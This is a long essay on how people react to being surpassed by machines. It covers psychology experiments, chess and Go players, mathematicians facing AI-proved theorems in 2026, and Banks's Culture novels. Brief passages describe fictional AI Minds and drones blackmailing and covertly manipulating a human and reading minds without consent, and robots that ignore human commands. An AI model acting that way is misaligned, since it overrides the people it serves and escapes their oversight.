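The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people who discussed such milestones often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. They tested whether people change their idea of what it means to be human when machines improve (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

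Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. AI shared ten of these, such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten included having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but by much less on the shared ones.

Around 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as personality, morality and relationships. In a later experiment, just telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

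Santoro and Monin also expected people to play down the attributes that AI shares with humans, but they didn't. People who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as the other participants did. This makes the result look less like wounded pride, since someone who resented a machine's logic would have an obvious reason to say logic didn't matter much.

The higher ratings for love and morality may not come from hurt feelings either. People can take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart", in which case their ratings depend on what they have just compared humans with. A Dane might describe the essence of being Danish differently after reading about Sweden than after reading about Brazil, without feeling insulted by either comparison.

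Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, report a similar pattern. In a preliminary study, an AI's defeat of a human Go champion threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined than others to see traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as ones where humans surpass machines. In a fourth study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in rationality put more value on such traits.

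Cha and colleagues explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others. When their group loses on one measure, they can protect their pride by choosing another, which psychologists call social creativity. If the participants were doing this, they felt some threat but had a quick and painless way to deal with it. Some mathematicians have responded to AI by redefining their work in a similar way.

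The remedy works only while AI lacks the traits people turn to. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new differences. Chatbots already tell jokes and seem to have personalities, so at least humor and personality now look doubtful on the list of distinctively human traits.

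People who discover that a trait isn't unique to humans don't necessarily think less of themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found that after exposure to language models, people considered mental attributes less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI inflicts a fourth wound on human self-regard.

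AI might instead harm individuals by changing how other people see them. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI has social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to it. They then see actual humans, especially employees, as less human and closer to the machine, and may treat them worse. For example, callers who spend all day talking to friendly bots might start to speak to a call-centre worker as if she were one, which could harm her even if AI had never hurt her pride. The effect was weaker when the AI had abilities that humans can't have, because people then saw a contrast between humans and the AI. An obviously superhuman AI might therefore do less of this harm than one that seems like a pleasant human colleague.

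### Robots that look human and do better

In other experiments, researchers ask people directly whether robots threaten what is special about humanity. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with one of two robots. One was an android with hair, skin and clothes, built as a copy of the engineer who designed it. The other was NAO, which has a head, arms and legs but is plainly a machine. Some participants learned that the new robots could outperform humans at tennis, weight-lifting, chess and problem-solving. The rest learned only that the robots could do these things.

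Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness." The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint:

| Robot and description | Threat to human identity | Threat to jobs, safety and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 3.87 | 4.33 |
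| NAO that outperforms humans | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 3.74 | 4.49 |

Among people told that the robots could outperform humans, those who saw the android scored 0.91 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) higher on identity threat than those who saw NAO. But people who heard that robots like NAO could beat them at chess and tennis felt no more threatened than those who heard only that NAO could play. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superior performance to matter by itself, but it didn't. The combination of human looks and superior ability explained only about 2% of the variation in identity threat (η² = 0.02).

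This counts against the simplest version of the fourth wound, in which being surpassed is enough to hurt. People don't seem to have doubted NAO's abilities, since the 85 participants in a pilot study considered the two robots about equally able to do the tasks. They may have regarded NAO as a tool, and people don't feel diminished by tools such as cranes. The android may also have bothered people because it was creepy, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for feelings such as repulsion.

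It's unclear which robot today's AI resembles more. Most systems that surpass people have no body, which makes them more like a crane. But many hold conversations, and some have a human name and a warm voice, so people may respond to them more as they did to the android.

Even the people who saw the superior android scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. They were also giving an opinion about humanity, and someone can agree that robots threaten human uniqueness without being upset by it.

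Obedience also seems to matter. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat both to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety. They also viewed robots more negatively and were more opposed to research on them. Both kinds of threat helped explain these attitudes, but the practical threats often mattered more.

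A robot that can ignore orders is both less controllable and more humanlike, so the experiment can't fully separate losing control from losing uniqueness. In *Stay back, clever thing!*, a laboratory study of 125 people, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) found that how much control people felt they had in the situation and how strongly they believed in human uniqueness each predicted how threatened they felt. These are correlations, but along with the stronger role of practical threats, they suggest that much of people's dislike of superior machines comes from the danger of not being able to stop them, which is a reasonable worry and has little to do with vanity.

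### Losing a job to a machine

Losing one's job is more personal than hearing about tennis-playing robots. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) compared how people feel about losing their work to a machine and to another person. They ran 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

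*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) describes the first experiments, in which participants read about a company that could replace its employees with either new staff or robots. When participants imagined this happening to others, 67% preferred the company to hire humans, but only 40% did when they imagined that their own jobs were at stake. Participants also felt sadder, angrier and more frustrated about other people's jobs going to robots than to humans, but they felt worse about a human taking their own.

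Granulo and colleagues explain this through social comparison. People judge their own worth by comparing themselves with others they consider similar, and they don't usually count machines among them. A cashier whose manager hires someone else to do her job may wonder what the new cashier has that she lacks. If a self-service till replaces her, she has less reason to ask, because nobody expects a cashier to scan as fast as a machine. Participants also found it less threatening to their self-worth to be replaced by a human who relied on AI, presumably because they could credit the technology.

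Participants saw a machine as a greater threat to their economic future than a human replacement. Puntoni told Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realise the difference in ability between themselves and robots may be permanent. Somebody who loses out to a better-trained colleague can take a course, but no course will make her as fast as the machine. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that participants weighed this worry against the relief to their pride, and consistently gave more weight to their pride. The researchers found similar effects in people who had recently become unemployed, so the pattern extends beyond imagined job losses.

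These results suggest that many people find losing a job to a machine less insulting than losing it to another person, which is almost the opposite of what a fourth wound would predict. People still prefer human replacements when others' jobs are at stake, which shows that they can care about humans keeping their place in the economy without feeling personally diminished when a machine takes their own job.

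The explanation depends on people still seeing AI as a different sort of thing from a person. In 2019 participants probably pictured factory robots and office software. If people came to see an AI as a rival colleague, losing to it might hurt as much as losing to a human colleague, and they would still have the economic worry.

Comparisons with AI sometimes favor people. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people who believed a creative work came from generative AI, rather than from a human peer, became more confident in their own ability at the same task. This is probably because they didn't rate AI highly as an artist, so they felt better by comparison. If so, the boost would shrink or reverse once they accepted that the AI was better than they were.

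AI may also make a task less satisfying without making people feel inferior. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) surveyed representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants all evaluated the same public health campaign slogans, but the researchers credited the slogans at random to either a human professional or an AI. People found the task less meaningful when they thought an AI had written the slogans. The label also affected how much effort they were willing to contribute.

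The slogans were equally good in both groups, so their quality can't explain the difference. Perhaps people like to feel they are helping another person, and an AI doesn't seem to need or appreciate their help. Losing that feeling is closer to not being needed than to being outranked, and it could affect someone who had never thought about humanity's place in the universe.

### Feeling small without feeling insulted

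Feeling small can also make people more willing to take advice from a machine. In 2023, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright published the experiments on God and AI that Luck mentions. In eight preregistered experiments with about 2,500 participants, people who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on choices ranging from films and food to investments and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they see less reason to prefer a human adviser.

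If this is correct, the humbling that Turing described needn't feel like an injury. A person may feel tiny under a night sky or in a cathedral and still be happy. However, the participants were thinking about a God whom many of them presumably loved, and AI might make people feel small in a less pleasant way. Considering an AI's film suggestion is also very different from accepting its authority, and the experiments didn't test whether people would be content to live under a superior machine.

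Experiments that remind people of God also have a mixed record. In 2015, other researchers repeated a well-known experiment with a much larger sample and failed to reproduce its finding that such reminders make people more generous. That experiment used a different method and measured a different outcome, so the failure doesn't refute Karataş and Cutright, but it is a good reason for independent teams to repeat their work.

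### A few minutes and several years

Most of these experiments measured what people said within minutes of reading an article or watching a video. Nobody asked participants in the android study the next day whether they still felt that robots threatened human uniqueness. A small rise on a seven-point scale could be the start of years of unease, or it could fade within hours.

People may well get used to superior machines. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people got used to an android's strange appearance after a few meetings, and employees who shared a workplace with a robot came to view it more favourably. But it is easier to get used to a machine's appearance than to its being better than you at your profession.

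Short studies can also miss harm. A student who hears that AI writes better than she does may feel fine that afternoon but practise less over the next five years because practising seems less worthwhile. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a study of journalism and communication students, says that comparison with something superior is most likely to make people feel deficient when they care about the skill and the gap looks hard to close. With a superintelligence, the gap would look hopeless to everybody, so the damage would depend mostly on how much each person cared about the skill. The study also cites research that followed workers over time and linked their employers' adoption of AI to lower confidence in their ability to find work.

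Averages can hide this variation. If one person in fifty reacted as strongly as Hofstadter did and the rest didn't mind, the average score would barely move, but many people would still be miserable. To find them, researchers would have to measure people's well-being before AI overtook them at something they loved, and then follow them for years. They would also need to separate the effects of losing standing from those of losing income, which is easiest among people who can still make a living from the same activity after a machine beats them at it.

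## What happened to players and mathematicians whom machines surpassed

Chess players were the first professionals in this position. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built for the purpose, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in New York. Something similar happened to Go players in 2016 and to mathematicians in 2026. All these people had spent much of their lives on one difficult skill before a machine overtook them, so their experience is an imperfect natural experiment on losing first place. Nobody can observe a world in which computers stayed bad at chess, and players who gave up in despair are harder to find than those who still win tournaments.

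### Chess after Deep Blue

Kasparov took the loss badly. He suggested that a human had secretly helped the machine, and asked for a rematch, which IBM refused. But the defeat did little harm to his standing. He was still at the top of the rating list when he retired in 2005, and people kept using the title "world champion" for a human. Gukesh Dommaraju of India won it in December 2024, at 18. Ordinary phones could by then run programs able to beat him, but crowds still welcomed him home, and the government of his home state, Tamil Nadu, gave him 50 million rupees (about $590,000).

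Far more people play chess now than in Kasparov's day. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are probably inactive. The growth is due much more to the internet, the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* than to machines. Still, it is good evidence that people will take up a game even when computers play it better.

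Prize money at the very top hasn't grown in the same way. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, while the 2024 title match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, worth far less after inflation. Deep Blue probably isn't the reason, since sponsors' interest in title matches has always gone up and down.

Chess programs, which players call engines, have also changed who can compete. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, credits them with the most globally diverse generation of top players ever, because good preparation no longer requires a famous coach. But professionals now spend a lot of time memorising long openings that they have tested with an engine. Magnus Carlsen, the best player of the 2010s, gave up his world title because he had lost the motivation to defend it. He now promotes a version of chess in which the pieces start on shuffled squares,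 so that memorised openings are of little use.

Human chess also depends on stopping players from getting help from computers. Organisers scan players for hidden devices, and websites close the accounts of people who use an engine. Teams of people and programs once looked like the future of the game, but they never replaced human-only contests.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and as late as 2015 many experts thought computers were about a decade away from beating the best players. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles, played five games against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and lost four. He had expected to win easily. After the third defeat he apologised and told reporters that the loss was his, not humanity's.

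Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his entire world, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had seen Go as an art that expressed the players' personalities, and he felt that an algorithm's efficiency had pushed that expression aside. He warned that other people would face the same problem and might not have a happy ending.

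Lee also had other reasons to retire. He had talked about it years before he played AlphaGo, he had quarrelled with South Korea's professional Go association, and younger players had overtaken him. Ke Jie of China, who was ranked first in the world when he lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in 2017, kept playing and won more world titles. Still, there is no reason to doubt what Lee said about himself. He evidently measured his worth against a machine, although most people whom Granulo and colleagues asked did not. The loss he described in 2024 is also hard to classify as a loss of rank, because a player who thinks he is making art can lose his reason to play even while everyone still admires him.

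Professional Go players played markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), which examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. Players also broke away from known sequences of moves more often, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before.

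Some of this improvement must be imitation. Professionals now study with these programs, and anyone who copies a program will do well on a test scored by that program. But people also learned from human masters by imitation, and the study rules out the idea that players simply lost heart and stopped trying. Lee's sadness is compatible with the improvement in play, since the people who gained most from the programs weren't necessarily the ones who had lost most to them.

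### Mathematics in 2026

Chess and Go players could see the machines coming for years. Many mathematicians felt that theirs arrived in a few months:

- In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, with an equation short enough for a tweet. According to Howlett, in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, this happened just days before the field's largest congress.
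- On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions or progress on ten open problems.
- On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids and carries a $1 million prize. People still dispute how much credit belongs to human mathematicians.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that humans had understood almost none of the proofs.
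- On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) covered the reactions of scientists who had built on it.
- On 20 November came a proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, about prime numbers. As Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports, Anthropic's models produced 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

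Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors. He told the students that their profession might not exist by the time they graduated, or might be very different, and that they should brace themselves. The students were angry and frustrated, and interrupted every slide with questions. One said they weren't sure what they were supposed to take away from the talk.

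In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. He added that he didn't expect anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He seems to have felt both the loss of rank and the loss of being needed, but he worried mostly about other people. He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers, and his 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to be a mathematician, she had maybe two more weeks.

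Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said after the October release that he had wept and woken his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said, according to Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026). A month earlier, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University had choked up in an interview with *Wired*. He explained in *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics* (2026) that he wasn't afraid for his job, since he was 67 and close to retirement, and that he found AI exhilarating to use. He thought he had been moved by trying to convey the 4,000-year story of his subject, in which each generation explains things to the next. This fear of losing a tradition can hurt even people whose own rank and income are safe.

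### Four stages of grief, and one excited professor

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sorted his colleagues' reactions into the first four of the five well-known stages of grief in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He gave an example of each:

| Stage | Buzzard's example |
|---|---|
| Denial | The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work. Some also promise not to use AI in research at all. |
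| Anger | Vladimir Lazić, a mathematician at Saarland University, who has published several critical pieces. |
| Bargaining | The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose senior members asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to help pay for people to understand the results. |
| Depression | A researcher on fluids who found the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing", a postdoc who was thinking of leaving, and a PhD student who wondered what the point was after ChatGPT proved a lemma at the first attempt. |

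Buzzard said he didn't mean the list as criticism, and that some of these people would insist they weren't grieving. They would have a point, especially about denial. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist and prominent member of the association, says he won't use AI and will "die on that hill", but he doesn't appear to deny that AI can prove theorems. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) used "denial" more literally, to mean the belief that models can't do real mathematics, and thought the community had already moved past it. Reingold told senior colleagues to "snap out of it" because younger ones needed their help, but said that junior mathematicians had every right to take their time.

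Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field, even though AI has affected his own work. He had been leading an effort to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and a month earlier he had published a post titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it".

These stories are about individuals, and people who weep or protest attract more attention than people who shrug, so we can't tell from them how a typical mathematician feels. But people of similar standing reacted very differently, and Strogatz said he was discombobulated on some days and exhilarated on others.

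The difference may depend partly on what each person enjoyed. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He fears for the field. Someone who wants above all to know why a theorem is true could be happy with a machine that helps. People who love being first might naturally take the news hardest, although Strogatz's tears don't fit that pattern.

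### Tao's proposal

The mathematician Terence Tao thinks his field should change what it rewards. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he lists several goals of mathematicians, such as solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. Solving a hard problem used to serve the other goals too, because it usually required inventing a technique, which other people then learned and used. The community could therefore reward solutions and still advance the other goals. But AI can produce solutions without the understanding that used to come with them. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

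Tao then divides problem-solving into five steps: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has made the first two much faster. If the other three don't speed up, proofs will accumulate faster than people can digest them. Tao adds that an explanation can be too smooth. As a young man he struggled through difficult papers by Jean Bourgain, and in doing so learned how Bourgain thought. A polished AI text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

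So Tao wants to move some of the prestige from those who first produce a proof to those who verify and digest it. In September, three days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, he also suggested that AI companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show why an idea is natural to try. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to rely less on publications and more on talks, discussion and mentoring when they hire.

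*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) doubts that checking and digesting proofs can become a new source of prestige for mathematicians. It argues that checking a flood of machine-made papers doesn't sound prestigious, and notes that when Tao published his own digestion of a new counterexample, he disclosed that he was reporting thoughts an AI had generated. The first objection may be too pessimistic, because communities can learn to admire new things, and judges and literary critics have high standing although they mostly assess what others produce. The second is more serious, because if AI can digest proofs too, the new source of prestige may not last much longer than the old one.

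### A retreat, or what the field always valued?

An outsider may suspect that mathematicians began to care about understanding when machines started beating them at proofs. Jordan Ellenberg more or less predicted this in a 2014 book. He wrote that once a laptop can do something, it isn't mathematics anymore, and that if machines took over much of what counted as research, mathematicians would reclassify that research as "computation" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

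Buzzard thinks that a few years ago many mathematicians would happily have agreed that the biggest prizes went to those who proved the hardest theorems, whereas now they spend a lot of time explaining that the prizes were for deep understanding. But he says cynicism about this change isn't justified, because experts have known for decades that a prize-winning result brings new understanding along with the theorem. He repeats an example of Scholze's about elliptic curves, a type of equation that mathematicians grade by rank. The two people who found a curve of rank 29 also gave a geometric explanation. The new curves of ranks 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said that mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

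The usual authority for Buzzard's view is "On proof and progress in mathematics", which the geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994. Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helped people think more clearly about mathematics, not by how many theorems they proved. He discussed the 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, which used a huge computation to show that four colours are enough for any map. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result, but that they wanted to understand why it was true.

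Thurston had also seen what happens when one party proves theorems too fast, because he had been that party. In the 1970s he solved so many problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that people advised students to avoid the subject since Thurston was cleaning it out. Most researchers left within a few years, although he believed that plenty of good questions remained. In his next field he put more effort into teaching others how he thought and less into proving everything himself, and the field grew. (He did have a personal interest in the argument, since two critics had just complained that he announced great insights without complete proofs.)

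Mathematicians valued explanation before 2026, but they now give it more weight. Before AI, a brilliant explanation of a known theorem rarely won anybody a professorship, while a badly written proof of a famous conjecture nearly always would have. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which grew out of a workshop held before the summer's results, already noted a tension between the values mathematicians profess and how they behave. The change in what they emphasize sets them apart from the people in Santoro and Monin's experiments, who didn't play down logic after reading about AI.

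The shift would be a mere retreat if understanding mattered only because machines lacked it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) come close to valuing it for that reason when they deny that OpenAI really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They say a real solution needs both a logical proof, which a computer can check, and an intelligible one, which people can grasp and build on. By that standard, an AI that explained the proof clearly enough could soon complete the solution. But they also argue that mathematics was never only about solving problems, so mathematicians would still have concepts to invent and questions to ask.

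In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) expects machines to take over those jobs as well. He thinks AI will have better taste in problems, teach better and organise knowledge better, and that companies which keep humans around to understand the results will lose to companies that don't. If he is right, nobody will need mathematicians to supply understanding, but they could still want it for themselves. Hearing a perfect explanation of a theorem from a machine doesn't take away the pleasure of understanding it. The value Thurston described can survive any advance in AI, but the salaries and prestige that used to come with it may not.

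### Spectators and customers

Mathematics differs from the games most in what people want from it. People pay to watch humans play chess, but Borretti says hardly anybody cares when two superhuman programs play each other. The result of a chess game is also useless outside chess, whereas mathematics helps people design drugs and predict orbits, so someone who needs a theorem will take it from whoever proves it fastest and cheapest. Buckmaster, who called September 2026 a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", concedes that nobody will watch two Fields medallists prove a theorem on a livestream. He rests his hopes for the subject on human understanding.

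The contrast isn't complete. Universities pay most mathematicians partly to teach, and may keep doing so as long as students want human teachers. Mathematics also has human-only contests, such as the olympiads for school pupils. In the summer of 2026 Aaronson taught theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a camp with paper, pencils and whiteboards. The children called out answers even though they knew that AI could do nearly all the puzzles better than any human. He asked himself whether he would even want solutions to the great open problems if getting them meant the end of such human practices (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*).

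The Association for Human Mathematics is in effect trying to create a human-only league for researchers. This will be much harder to police than chess, because an arbiter can keep phones away from two players for an afternoon, but nobody can watch a mathematician for the two years that a proof may take. Talks and oral examinations, which Etingof and Gerovitch favour for other reasons, are probably the closest mathematics can get to that kind of supervision.

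Losing the jobs could also damage the activity itself. Borretti, a programmer, still writes code for pleasure now that AI writes most of it, but he finds it demoralising to wonder whether anybody would use a library he wrote. He thinks very few people can keep up a difficult activity for long without feeling useful or earning any status. Amateur chess players manage it, perhaps because they have clubs, ratings and opponents of their own strength. A lone amateur who spends ten years on a theorem that a machine could prove in a few hours would have none of these. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would disappear.

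The three groups have also had very different amounts of time to adjust. Gukesh was born nine years after Deep Blue's victory, so machines have been better than the best human players all his life, and this doesn't seem to have spoiled chess for him. Lee was still unhappy eight years after his defeat. The mathematicians who wept did so within weeks of the news. If today's students can still find positions in mathematics, they might come to feel about theorem-provers as Gukesh feels about chess engines.

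### Beaten at a skill, but not ruled

None of these people lost political power. AlphaGo, for example, had no control over when or whether Lee played. All three groups kept their votes and their property, and could still turn the program off. They can tell us something about how it feels to lose first place in a skill, or to be less needed, but very little about how people would feel if machines made the decisions that govern their lives.

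The mathematicians came nearest to a struggle over control. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians were "severely misaligned" (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The companies didn't stop, but they changed how they released results, and in October OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand the new proofs. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and to decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing. They are still free to do so, though they can't make the companies agree. But their dispute was with companies run by humans, which a government could have restrained by law.

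After Kasparov retired from chess, he joined the political opposition in Russia. The police arrested him, and in 2013 he left the country because he feared prosecution. He had lost a match and some pride to Deep Blue, but he left home because of a government whose members would have had no chance against him at chess.

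## Can people live well without being in charge?

Nobody has yet lived in a society run by kind machines, so writers have had to imagine one. The best-known attempt is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, mostly on ships and huge artificial worlds. They have no money or laws, and nobody has to work. They stay healthy for three or four centuries, and glands in their brains release drugs on command. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and worlds, and nearly all the Minds are kind.

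Banks decided that his characters would mostly be happy, so the novels can't show how real people would feel. They are useful, though, because he removed poverty, disease and cruel rulers from the characters' lives. If something is still missing, it probably has to do with the Minds.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

In *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless." People deal with this urge through Contact, a service that seeks out less fortunate civilisations and often interferes in their history to improve it. Few citizens ever join Contact, but Banks wrote in *A few notes on The Culture* that its good works let the rest feel "vicariously useful", much as people feel proud of a lifeboat service they only donate to. In an interview with Roberts (2014), he compared the Culture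 at its worst to the lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers, though he thought this was better than nothing.

Any citizen can call a ballot on any issue, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. But a machine usually carries out the decision, while people take turns as liaison officers. Banks says the levers of power are widely distributed "and very short." He describes the position of humans on a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites," though even an arrogant Mind will at least pretend to listen when they ask for a detour to see a supernova.

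Some readers take that joke seriously and consider the Culture a dystopia of well-kept pets. The novels contain plenty of evidence for this view. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Minds want Gurgeh, a champion game player, to travel to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a game. A drone helps him cheat in a match at home and then blackmails him into going. The same drone goes with him in disguise, and Gurgeh never finds out. In *Excession* (1996), one ship reads people's minds without permission. The other Minds give it an obscene nickname and avoid it, but they don't stop it. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* cites the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the main plot of that novel over the humans' heads.

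The usual defence of the Minds is that human rulers would be worse. A commentator quoted in *The Culture*, an encyclopedia-style article, says that giving the Minds all the power takes what is best in humans and places it "beyond corruption." A Mind doesn't need money, fear old age or have relatives to favour. Kasparov would certainly have been safer under a Mind than he was in Moscow. But the Minds could protect people from tyrants without also running transport, factories and foreign policy. The defence also shows only that people need the Minds, which doesn't help anyone who is unhappy about not being needed in return.

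### The need to be needed

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Minds are the Culture's main problem, even though they are kind. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children fight the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats her, so the children are "just along for the ride." Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly as follows:

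1. People with human emotions need to be needed.
2. The Minds can do everything that people do, and do it better, so they don't need people.
3. Roles that the Minds hand out to give people meaning don't meet the need, because a Mind could do the same job in a moment.
4. So people with human emotions shouldn't have to share a playing field with superintelligences.

Yudkowsky uses the Culture's Contact section as an example of a role that fails. He argues that the Minds could do Contact's good works faster without human help, and that rescuing people can't give life a lasting purpose because the rescuers will eventually run out of people to rescue. He adds that a good life shouldn't need good works to justify it. If the Culture's way of life isn't worth living for its own sake, its citizens should change it.

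Yudkowsky believes the universe is so large that it probably contains vast numbers of greater minds. That doesn't upset him, but he objects to having them nearby, which fits the evidence that people mostly compare themselves with those around them. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. Many people probably would. But an employee might also prefer the same salary without a boss, and that doesn't show that the company could pay her without one. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that the Minds are then a necessary evil, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the harm they do outweighs the benefits.

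His first premise is also less certain than he makes it sound. Some people struggle badly when they retire, while others are delighted to be needed less. Nobody knows how common each reaction would be if everyone were rich and had friends.

Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences off the human playing field. He would start with one that has no consciousness, so that it would be a powerful process rather than a new participant in human life. Someone would still have to decide which problems it should leave for people to solve. If it cured cancer, nobody would need oncologists, but few patients would agree to die so that oncologists could feel useful. A superintelligence that kept rivals away and decided which problems to leave unsolved would also have the unchecked power that Sparrow objects to.

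He also suggests letting existing people become more intelligent, at whatever pace is good for them, until they are Minds themselves. One reader replied that among six billion people, somebody will want to go as fast as possible. The first person to become a Mind could make everybody else's efforts unnecessary, just as an AI would. Society could limit the pace, but it would then be holding back one person's intelligence because other people weren't ready.

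New people might instead be given emotions that don't leave them feeling overshadowed. This wouldn't help anyone already alive, and whoever chose those emotions would decide what future people object to. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions the lower castes to be glad that they don't have to think as hard as the higher ones. Another reader of the essay proposes creating people with little interest in status, so that existing people have somebody to impress. They would exist largely as an audience, which seems a poor reason to create anybody.

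### Purpose when nothing needs doing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more optimistic. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. This goes far beyond unemployment, which Bostrom calls "shallow redundancy". In "deep redundancy", even private projects lose their practical point (Hammerton, 2024). Nobody needs to jog if tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, or to study Spanish if an AI can edit the language into the brain.

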